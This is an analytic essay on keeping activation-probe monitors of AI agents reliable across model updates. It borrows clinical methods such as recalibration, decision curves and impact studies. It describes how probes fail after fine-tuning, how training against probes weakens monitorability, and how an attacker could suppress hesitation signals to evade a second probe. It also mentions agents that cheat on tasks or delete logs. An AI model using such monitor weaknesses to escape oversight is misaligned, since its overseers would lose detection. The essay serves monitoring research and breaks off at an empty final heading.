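A probe's ranking often survives a model update, but its false-alarm rate can change drastically, and fine-tuning can damage the ranking too. Clinical researchers check for this kind of change with temporal validation, usually by testing the predictor on later patients at the same hospitals.

### How clinical predictions go out of date

Patients may become older or sicker, which is a change in case mix. Better care may lower the risk for patients with the same characteristics, which changes the base rate. The effect of a single predictor may also weaken, for instance if a new drug makes diabetes less dangerous during surgery.

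EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, shows how far predictions can drift. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |

The predicted risk rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Meanwhile, fewer died, probably because surgery and anesthesia had improved. EuroSCORE's overestimate of deaths grew from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.7. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate.

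The effects of individual predictors can be more stable. In *Validation of prediction models*, Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues (2017) compared 14,857 heart-failure patients from two periods about five years apart. The odds of death were 11% lower in the later period for patients with the same characteristics. Only one of eleven predictors, cirrhosis of the liver, had a significantly different effect. With eleven independent tests, there is a 43% chance of at least one such result even if none of the effects has changed.

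Even when many effects change, the changes can partly cancel out. In a registry of Polish intensive-care patients, *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between eras. A fixed model still ranked later patients well and had a calibration slope near 1, and only its intercept had shifted.

### Replacing the measuring instrument

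A probe faces the same drift in its cases, because users bring new tasks. Gao's AgentDojo thresholds failed on new tasks even though the model was the same. But developers also change the network whose activations the probe reads. Keeping the probe's old threshold after an update is like replacing a hospital's blood analyzer with one that uses a different scale and keeping the old cutoff for a normal result. The updated model may also misbehave more often or in new ways.

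Suppose an update adds the same vector d to every activation. The score z from a linear probe with weights w then changes by w·d in every case. The ranking of cases and the AUROC stay the same, but the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold can change. If the z values of well-behaved cases are normally distributed and the threshold flags the top 1% of them, an upward shift of one standard deviation raises the false-alarm rate to about 9%. Other updates rotate or stretch the activations so that the difference between well-behaved and misbehaving cases no longer lines up with w, and the AUROC can fall too.

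Training a model against a probe can also weaken the probe's signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this effect for probes that stayed fixed during training. The effect has no close counterpart in medicine.

### Duan's test of twelve updates

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models and scored the same held-out prompts with the unchanged probes.

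Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The other seven were fine-tunes with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights. Three kept those matrices separate, three merged them into the weights, and one used QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model. With six layers and five training samples per probe, this gave 2,520 combinations, excluding some quantized versions of Gemma that were unavailable.

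| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan concludes that QLoRA is especially damaging, but the safety data may explain some of the difference. The QLoRA fine-tune used only safety data, while the LoRA fine-tunes also covered general instructions and removing personal information.

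The probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a drop of at least 0.05 in 57% of combinations, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. These averages include quantization, which rarely did harm. After fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of the combinations for personal information had such a drop. This may be partly because two of the seven fine-tunes changed how the model handled personal information. But retraining a behavior doesn't always ruin the probe for it, since the refusal probes still worked well after safety training.

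AUROC understates some of the decline in performance. The median loss in AUROC for the high-stakes probes was only 0.014, but their median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

The 2,520 combinations are far from independent, because they involve only two models, and merged and separate LoRA damaged almost exactly the same probes. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often fine-tuning would damage probes on other models.

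### The signal moved

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models' activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. So the updated models still represented the difference between the two kinds of prompt, but in a slightly different direction.

This suggested a repair that needs no labels. Duan ran the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new versions of a model, and fitted a matrix A that converts new activations into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then scores a converted activation h′ as

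z = w·(Ah′) + b

Duan tried this on 216 combinations. The probe was still good enough in 105, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. Realignment matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two versions.

The standard for success was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, so one that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71. The results were often much better than that. The best realigned probes for personal information had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.86, about the same as before the update.

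A bigger limitation is that all the labels described the prompts. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it, so the correct labels stayed the same after each update. An early warning has to forecast what the model will do, and an updated agent may behave well on a task where the old one misbehaved. Both models were also small, and none of the updates was a new model generation.

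### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUROC can stay nearly the same after much larger updates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and then used the same probes on a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts and −0.015 to +0.053 on another. A probe's score depends only on movement along its weight vector, so a large rotation can leave the score almost unchanged.

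This conflicts with Duan's results less than it seems. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that contain similar alarming words. Duan used the same set for the refusal probes, which were the most stable of Duan's four types.

An alarm can stop working after a model update even if its AUROC is stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and kept both fixed in 18 tests on 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one.

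In the worst case, the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-following version raised the false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 15.1%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. A later Mistral update instead cut the detection rate from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. No probe in the 18 tests came close to losing 0.05 AUROC, so all of them would have met Duan's criteria.

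The step from a base model to its first fine-tuned version seems particularly risky. In Shire and Kim's test of OLMo-2, the false-alarm rate rose almost sixfold at that step but by only 5 to 6% at each of the next two. The prompt format also changed at the first step, so the new weights may not be the only cause. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the direction of its probes for OLMo models. The direction was almost identical across all the fine-tuned versions (cosine similarity of at least 0.998) but differed more from the base model's (0.72 or 0.83, depending on model size).

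### The ladder of updating

Medical statisticians have a standard sequence of repairs for an outdated prediction model, ordered from smallest change to largest. The guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* says to measure the old model's performance on the new data before changing anything. Each step has a rough equivalent for probes.

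| Clinical step | New formula | Repair for a probe | Cases needed from the updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the intercept | a + z | Move the threshold | Well-behaved cases |
| Recalibrate the slope | a + b × z | Rescale the scores | Labeled cases of both kinds |
| Re-estimate | New weights for the same inputs | Retrain the probe on the same layer | More labeled cases of both kinds |
| Rebuild | New inputs or a new type of model | Choose a new layer, design or training set | Enough for a complete new validation |

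*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* recalibrated and re-estimated a model of live births after fertility treatment. Recalibration shrank every weight by about a quarter, while re-estimation corrected each predictor's weight separately. The re-estimated weight for one type of treatment fell from 0.216 to almost zero.

Small corrections to a prediction model often achieve most of the improvement that updating it can bring. For a model used in early pregnancy, *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* reports a Brier score of 0.172 before updating, 0.165 after correcting the intercept and 0.158 after recalibrating the slope. Re-estimating all the weights lowered it only to 0.157, and adding a predictor lowered it to 0.150. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that re-estimation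 never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data.

The right repair for a probe depends on what the update damaged. Moving the threshold or rescaling the scores can't improve the ranking, so neither would have fixed the losses that Duan found. But moving the threshold suits the failures in Shire and Kim's tests. When they reset it using 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the average false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target in all nine tests where they tried this. This repair doesn't necessarily restore the detection rate. For the worst-affected Mistral probe, it was 40% before the update and 35% after the repair.

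Realignment has no clear place on the clinical ladder. The closest equivalent would be converting the new blood analyzer's readings to the old scale. Realignment can restore the probe's ranking and still leave its threshold wrong. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the realignment, each on 27 updates or fine-tunes. The false-alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 with the other. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore set its threshold again.

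Sometimes the predictor has to be rebuilt, as happened in surgery with EuroSCORE II in 2012. A new generation of language model may have activation vectors of a different length, and the old probe then can't compute a score.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) offers a possible way around this. It describes each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed example prompts, so the probe receives the same number of inputs from every model. Probes that used these inputs to detect unsafe answers to one set of prompts had an AUROC of 0.875 on the model they were trained on and 0.836 on a different model. For probes that identified which of two answers was true, the AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.731. A company could use a transferred probe while it collects labels for a new one, but it would have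 to check whether the AUROC had dropped a little or a lot.

### When to test again

Makers of medical AI devices also have to decide which updates require new evidence. Guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration in August 2025 lets a manufacturer describe changes in advance and then make them without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some changes still require a new application. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) says that such a plan should specify what may change, how the manufacturer will test each type of change, and which results in real use would trigger action.

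A similar plan for a probe might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Quantization | Spot-check the false-alarm and detection rates |
| Any fine-tuning, however small | Measure both rates at the current threshold before relying on the probe again |
| New system prompt or prompt format | Same as for fine-tuning |
| New model generation | Build a new probe and validate it from the start |
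| No change to the model | Test on a schedule, and whenever the share of runs that raise an alarm leaves a range set in advance |

The first two rows follow Duan's recommendations. Duan also trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, but recommends using it only to decide which probes to check first. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that the heart-risk model QRISK is updated every year by its developers. A yearly schedule would be far too slow for a language model that changes every few weeks.

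AUROC is a poor basis for deciding when to act after an update. Shire and Kim examined 156 combinations of update and layer. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught only 2% of the combinations in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. Comparing the number of alarms on stored harmless prompts before and after the update caught 94% of them and wrongly flagged 11% of the other combinations. This check takes little work because a harmless prompt is still harmless after the update.

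Checking a probe that forecasts an agent's misbehavior takes more work. The updated agent may cheat on a task that the old version completed honestly, so the company has to rerun its test tasks and find out what the updated agent did. The company also needs new examples of misbehavior, because the probe could keep a false-alarm rate of 1% and no longer detect anything.

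## When is it worth acting on the alarm?

It is worth acting on an alarm if the risk of misbehavior among flagged runs exceeds the threshold probability, the risk at which the action's expected benefits equal its expected harms. This threshold differs from one action to another.

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a way to test this with the data from an ordinary validation study. Older measures of accuracy ignored the consequences of errors, while full decision analyses often needed information on costs and preferences that validation studies don't collect. Besides the validation data, the analyst needs only a reasonable range for the threshold probability.

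### From indifference to net benefit

Suppose that acting on a run that would have misbehaved brings a benefit B, compared with leaving the run alone, and that acting on a well-behaved run does a harm H. If the risk of misbehavior is p, acting gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. An operator who is indifferent at that risk considers the two equal:

p × B = (1 − p) × H, which means H / B = p / (1 − p)

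So the odds of the threshold probability give the cost of a false alarm, measured in true alarms. If a monitor raises TP true alarms and FP false alarms in N runs, the total gain is TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by B and by N gives

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × p/(1 − p)

A net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as 7 true alarms per 100 runs with no false alarms at all.

An operator can follow two policies without any predictor. Acting on no run has a net benefit of zero. Acting on every run has a net benefit of

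base rate − (1 − base rate) × p/(1 − p)

A predictor has to beat both acting on every case and acting on none. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give an example of a reasonable-looking test that doesn't. Of 100 men with a suspicious blood result, 25 have aggressive prostate cancer, and doctors normally biopsy all 100. A new marker flags 72 of them, including 22 of the 25 with cancer. At a threshold probability of 10%, the marker has a net benefit of 0.164, compared with 0.167 for biopsying everyone, because missing three cancers outweighs sparing 25 men a needless biopsy. At 20%, the marker is better, with a net benefit of 0.095 compared with 0.063.

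### Where the probe helps

In the running example, the probe raises 80 true and 999 false alarms in 100,000 runs. At a threshold probability of 1%, its net benefit is 0.0008 − 0.00999/99, or about 0.0007 per run, compared with −0.009 for acting on every run. The table multiplies these figures by 100,000, so one unit equals one true alarm.

| Threshold probability | Follow the probe | Act on every run | Act on none |
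|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 79.9 | 90.0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 79.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 69.9 | −909 | 0 |
| 5% | 27.4 | −5,158 | 0 |
| 10% | −31.0 | −11,000 | 0 |

Following the probe is better than both doing nothing and acting on every run only when the threshold probability is between about 0.02% and 7.4%. The probe flags 1,079 runs, of which 80 misbehave, so acting on them is better than doing nothing only if the threshold is below their 7.4% risk. Of the 98,921 unflagged runs, 20 misbehave, so leaving them alone is better than acting on everything only if the threshold is above their 0.02% risk.

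Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, proves that the same two limits apply to any predictor. The upper limit is the positive predictive value, and the lower limit is the risk among unflagged cases. The net benefit can also be written as

net benefit = share of cases flagged × (positive predictive value − p) / (1 − p)

A company that investigates only the probe's alarms can therefore find out whether acting on them is better than doing nothing, but not whether it is better than acting on every run.

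### Drawing and reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. To draw one, an analyst would:

1. Choose a reasonable range of threshold probabilities for the action in question.
2. At each value of p, flag every run with a predicted risk of at least p, and count the true and false alarms.
3. Calculate the net benefit.
4. Do the same for acting on every run, acting on none, and any rival monitor.

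If the monitor raises alarms without estimating risks, it flags the same runs at every p, as in the table above. A probe with well-calibrated scores would flag fewer runs as p rises, so it could be useful over a wider range of p.

The line for acting on no run is flat at zero. The line for acting on every run starts at the base rate on the far left and crosses zero where p equals the base rate. At any p, the policy with the highest line is best. When misbehavior is rare, a linear scale would crowd the relevant values of p against the left edge, so a logarithmic scale works better. Hoessly suggests also plotting the positive predictive value against p, because net benefits close to zero are hard to tell apart by eye.

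The operator has to settle the range of thresholds first, from the harms involved, and then use these curves to check whether the probe is best throughout that range. People often use the curves to choose the threshold instead, which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain is the wrong order in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. For example, if a probe does best between 3% and 5%, that doesn't mean the operator should act at 3%.

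Net benefits at different thresholds aren't directly comparable either. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that net benefit fixes the value of a true alarm at 1 for every threshold p, although catching a case may be worth more with one intervention than with another.

Like other measures, net benefit is too high when calculated on the training data. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) found in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that repeated cross-validation corrected the decision curve well.

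Analysts disagree about whether decision curves need confidence intervals. In classical decision theory, the best choice is the option with the highest expected value, even if its advantage isn't statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty anyway. This seems right for probes, since a net benefit estimated from only a few dozen misbehaving cases can easily have the wrong sign.

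### A threshold for each action

Solving the indifference equation for p gives

p = H / (H + B)

The table applies this to four responses to an alarm. The dollar amounts are invented, but the ordering is probably realistic.

| Action | Harm if the run was fine | Benefit if it would have misbehaved | Threshold probability | Best policy with this probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a full log | $0.10 | $1,000 | 0.01% | Log every run |
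| Have a second model review the run | $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% | Review flagged runs |
| Have a person review the run | $180 | $7,120 | 2.5% | Review flagged runs |
| Stop the run | $2,000 | $8,000 | 20% | Don't stop a run because of the alarm alone |

So the same probe can be unnecessary for one action, useful for two others and harmful for the fourth.

The benefit of acting on an alarm depends on how well the action works. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents some heart attacks but causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is 10% or more. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%. So a company doesn't really know its threshold for stopping a run unless it knows how often stopping prevents the damage.

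### Sending the alarms to a reviewer

The company can combine two of these actions by having a person review each flagged run and stopping only the runs the reviewer judges to be misbehaving. Suppose a review costs $80, and the reviewer recognizes 90% of misbehaving runs but misjudges 5% of well-behaved ones. Reviewing a well-behaved run then costs $80 plus a 5% chance of a $2,000 mistake, which averages to the $180 in the table. Reviewing a misbehaving run has a 90% chance of gaining $8,000, which averages to the $7,120 in the table after subtracting the $80 review.

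Net benefit has to subtract the cost of the reviews. Vickers and colleagues call this "test harm" and estimate it by asking how many tests a doctor would do to find one case if the test were perfect. If a doctor would order at most 30 scans, the harm of each scan is 1/30 of the benefit of a true positive. Here, a review costs a hundredth of the $8,000 gained by stopping a misbehaving run, so 1,079 reviews reduce net benefit by the equivalent of about 11 true alarms.

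| Policy, per 100,000 runs | Misbehaving runs stopped | Well-behaved runs stopped | Reviews | Net benefit, in correct stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every flagged run | 80 | 999 | 0 | −170 |
| Review flagged runs, stop confirmed ones | 72 | 50 | 1,079 | 49 |
| Review every run, stop confirmed ones | 90 | 4,995 | 100,000 | −2,159 |

The cascade gains about $390,000 per 100,000 runs, while neither the probe nor the reviewer is worth using alone. The cascade lets through 28 misbehaving runs, 20 that the probe missed and 8 that the reviewer cleared.

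The calculation assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on flagged runs as on others. This is optimistic, because well-behaved runs that the probe wrongly flags may look suspicious to a person too. The cascade remains worthwhile until the reviewer mistakes about a quarter of these runs for misbehavior.

The second stage can also be another probe, which uses much less compute. *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026) describes such a system for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. The system uses signs of hesitation during those steps to decide which inputs to send to the second probe. Its developers warn that an attacker could write prompts that suppress the hesitation and so evade the second probe.

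### Catastrophic harms

If misbehavior could be catastrophic, the threshold probability falls toward zero, and checking every run becomes the best policy. This limits how useful probes are, and decision curve analysis reflects it. In the 2019 guide's example of a prostate cancer model, doctors with a threshold below 2 or 3% do better by biopsying everyone.

However, catastrophic misbehavior is presumably much rarer than misbehavior in general, so it needs its own base rate. Suppose one misbehaving run in 10,000 would cause $1 billion of damage that a human review would prevent. Leaving aside lesser harms, a $180 review is worth its cost if the risk of catastrophe is above a threshold probability of about 1 in 5.6 million. The risk is 1 in 135,000 among flagged runs and 1 in 49 million among unflagged ones, so the company should still review only the flagged runs. If the damage were $100 billion,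 the threshold would be about 1 in 560 million, and the company should review every run. This assumes that the probe detects catastrophic misbehavior as well as it detects ordinary misbehavior, which would be very hard to verify with so few cases.

A company may also have too few reviewers to check everything. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decisions that an operator can make independently from those that share a fixed budget. Net benefit at a fixed threshold suits the first kind. When the company can review only a fixed number of runs, it should prefer the probe that puts the most misbehaving runs among them.

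### Harms that are hard to price

Nobody knows exactly how much harm an agent does by deceiving a user, but the analyst needs only a plausible range of thresholds. Medical researchers get one by asking clinicians practical questions. In an example by Vickers and colleagues, a urologist says he wouldn't do more than about 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. He rules out thresholds below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and he can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk of aggressive cancer were above 20%. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model, discussions with clinicians from several countries gave a range of 5 to 40%, and the model beat both reference policies across that range.

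A company could ask its engineers how many flagged runs they would read to catch one agent deleting logs. Answers from 20 to 200 would correspond to thresholds from 5% down to 0.5%. The probe in the running example is best over that whole range, so the engineers wouldn't have to agree on a number.

A company that stops every flagged run in the example accepts 12.5 false stops for each correct one, even if it never decided how many false stops are acceptable.

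### The base rate of the test set

Net benefit depends on the base rate, so a decision curve from an artificially balanced test set can be badly misleading. In the table, the probe's detection rate stays at 80% and its false-alarm rate stays at 1%.

| Base rate | Thresholds at which the probe beats both policies |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% to 99% |
| 1% | 0.2% to 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% to 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.002% to 0.8% |

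The ranges for base rates of 50% and 0.1% don't overlap. At the 2.5% threshold for human review, results on the balanced test would support reviewing every run. At a base rate of 0.01%, even the flagged runs wouldn't be worth reviewing.

The remedy is to calculate net benefit from the two rates and an estimate of the real base rate:

net benefit = detection rate × base rate − false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × p/(1 − p)

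*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) adapts the method to case-control samples by replacing the sample's base rate with the real one. This correction works only if the true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in deployment as in the sample. When the real base rate is uncertain, the analyst can draw a curve for each plausible value.

Some researchers divide net benefit by the base rate, which makes 1 the maximum and allows comparisons between places. Van Calster and colleagues report others' objection that the base rate is an important part of a predictor's usefulness. The objection has some merit when misbehavior is rare. At a threshold of 1%, the probe's standardized net benefit of 0.70 sounds impressive, but the gain amounts to only 70 true alarms in 100,000 runs.

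### Whether to penalize miscalibration

In a decision curve, p sets both how heavily a false alarm counts and the predicted risk at which the monitor raises an alarm. A miscalibrated predictor therefore flags the wrong runs and loses net benefit, even if it ranks them perfectly. According to Hoessly, a predictor that overestimates risk flags too many safe runs and can do worse than never acting, mostly at thresholds above the base rate. If it underestimates risk, it misses too many dangerous runs and can do worse than acting on every run, mostly at thresholds below the base rate. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) calls a model "clinically harmful" if it does worse than the better of these two reference policies at any threshold. That seems too strict if the model does worse only at thresholds nobody would use.

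Other analysts prefer expected cost. They assign a cost to each of the two kinds of error, then choose the score threshold that minimizes the total. This measure doesn't penalize miscalibration, because the best threshold compensates for it. For ADNEX, which underestimated risk, Van Calster and colleagues found that expected cost was lowest when the threshold for acting was a predicted risk of 6% instead of 10%.

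The choice between a decision curve and expected cost depends on how the operator will use the scores. An operator who treats them as probabilities bears the full loss from miscalibration, which an ordinary decision curve includes. That loss would be especially large for a probe trained on balanced data. Most operators of probes would instead set the threshold on their own data. For them, expected cost is more accurate, provided they choose the threshold and measure the cost on different data.

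Millard and colleagues recommend adding an "upper envelope" to the plot, which shows the net benefit at each p with the best possible score threshold. The gap between the envelope and the original curve is the net benefit that recalibration alone could add.

A model that is well calibrated overall can still lead to wrong decisions for some groups. Hoessly constructs an example with 50 men and 50 women in which a model's predictions are correct on average and, at a threshold of 50%, it has a higher net benefit than both policies. But the flagged men have a risk of 40% and the unflagged women have a risk of 60%, so the model leads to the wrong action for both groups. A company whose agents do very different kinds of work should draw a separate curve for each kind.

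### What probe studies report instead

Few, if any, published studies of activation probes seem to use decision curves. Machine learning research in general relies on other measures. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to analyze 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and AUROC at the third, which focuses on health. Medical researchers often leave out clinical utility too, as *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning, and Large Language Models* (Bašković and Pogorelić, 2026) found for predictions about appendicitis in children.

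A few kinds of result come close. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests language models that read an agent's task and output, reports the miss rate and the false-alarm rate as a tradeoff between safety and operating cost, but assigns no weight to either error. Cost-performance curves, such as Paganelli and colleagues' comparison of success rates at different levels of spending, usually include the cost of computation but not the harm done by mistakes.

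Gao and De Negri et al. report the most useful substitute, the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm budget. A reader can combine it with a base rate to calculate net benefit. In Gao's audit, the joint monitor for high-stakes inputs detected 64.2% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. If 1% of real inputs were high-stakes and both rates carried over, following its alarms would beat both reference policies at thresholds between about 0.4% and 48%. That range probably includes the threshold for having a second model review the input. The AgentDojo monitor that raised no alarms at the 5% budget had a net benefit of zero at every threshold, the same as having no monitor.

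*A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of heart patients, gives a decision curve and the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30%. The equivalent for a probe would take only a few rows, listing the true alarms, false alarms and missed cases per 100,000 runs at the thresholds for review and for shutdown.

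## Does acting on the alarm improve what happens?

Acting on an alarm sometimes helps, sometimes changes nothing and sometimes does harm, even when the forecast is accurate. A decision curve can't show which will happen, because choosing the threshold probability already requires assuming how well the response works. This is why medical researchers are expected to run an impact study after validation.

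### Hospital alerts

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated an alert system that the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente introduced in stages at 19 Californian hospitals. Every hour, the system estimated each ward patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours and raised an alert if the risk reached 8%. The predictor was unremarkable, with an AUROC of 0.82 and a detection rate of 49%, but the response to its alerts was more elaborate. Nurses at a remote site reviewed each alert and contacted a rapid-response nurse, who had no regular patients and could assess the person at once. The remote nurses then checked that staff followed the protocol.

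The study compared 15,487 hospital stays with an alert to 28,462 that would have triggered one if the system had already been running. After adjustment for patient differences, mortality within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (95% interval 10 to 22%). But the order in which hospitals adopted it was mostly not random, and they added staff and training along with the predictor, so how much of the benefit came from the forecasts is unknown.

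Less elaborate responses to alarms have done worse. *A trial of a real-time alert for clinical deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013), a randomized trial on eight wards, sent alerts to the nurse manager by text message. The forecasts were good, in that 10.4% of patients who crossed the alert threshold died, compared with 1.2% of the others. But patients who crossed the threshold were just as likely to die on wards that received the messages as on wards that didn't. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) displayed risk scores on a heart ward without requiring any response, and found no improvement over 10,422 visits.

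Alerts that required a skilled team to respond made little difference to how many patients needed intensive care in *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014). Among its 571 patients, 17.8% needed intensive care with the alerts and 18.2% without. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, pooled the randomized evidence and estimated that alerts from predictive models multiply the odds of death by 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Their main estimate leaves out CONCERN, a trial in 74 hospital units that included intensive care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with CONCERN's warning system and 0.95% in the others.

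### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Some of the closest evidence on AI agents comes from a monitor that uses text rather than activations. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a "critic" to predict at each step whether an agent would fail its task. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on unseen tasks.

They then let the critic intervene up to three times per run, whenever it predicted a risk of failure above 60%. In one version, the system undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. In the other, the system kept the action but warned the agent that it was likely to fail. They tried each version with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones. The table shows how often three agents succeeded without the critic and with the best of these four variants.

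| Benchmark | Agent | Without critic | Best variant | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions needing several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
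| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

On HotPotQA, all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. When asked what year a radio show began, the Qwen agent immediately gave the correct answer, 1974. With the critic running, the agent was interrupted three times, searched at length and answered 2004. MiniMax often got stuck in a loop where its actions kept being undone, and the share of questions it never answered rose from 3% to 46%.

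### When intervention raises the success rate

Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × r > d − p × d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (r + d) > d, so intervention helps only if

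p > d / (r + d)

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the recovery and disruption rates in a small pilot. For Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, they found that intervening rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed and disrupted 56% of those that would have succeeded. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so intervention should raise its success rate by about 0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56 = 4.5 percentage points.

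Intervention helped in the full test of 202 tasks, but less than the pilot implied. The agent failed 94% of those tasks. At that failure rate the formula predicts a gain of 8 points, but the best variant gained 2.8. Because the agent rarely succeeds, the pilot probably included only about 16 successful runs that intervention could disrupt, so its estimate of the disruption rate was very uncertain. A pilot this small can help an operator avoid a bad intervention, but it shouldn't be trusted to estimate the size of a gain.

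Vasudev and colleagues conclude, with some good evidence, that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent responds to interruption. With Qwen on HotPotQA, the success rate was 57% without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted, and 49% with equally frequent random interruptions. Even a perfect critic that intervened only on runs that would otherwise fail would have gained just 4 to 8 points.

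But the critic was a poor alarm despite its AUROC. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, it intervened at least three times on 78, although Qwen alone failed only 42. So it interrupted at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of at least 62% per run. The disruption rate is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the share of interrupted successes that then fail. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% therefore can't have a disruption rate above 1%, even if every interrupted success then fails. Raising the critic's threshold didn't bring the success rate back to 57%, but each threshold was tested on only 100 questions, too few to detect differences of a few points.

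### Task success and harm prevented

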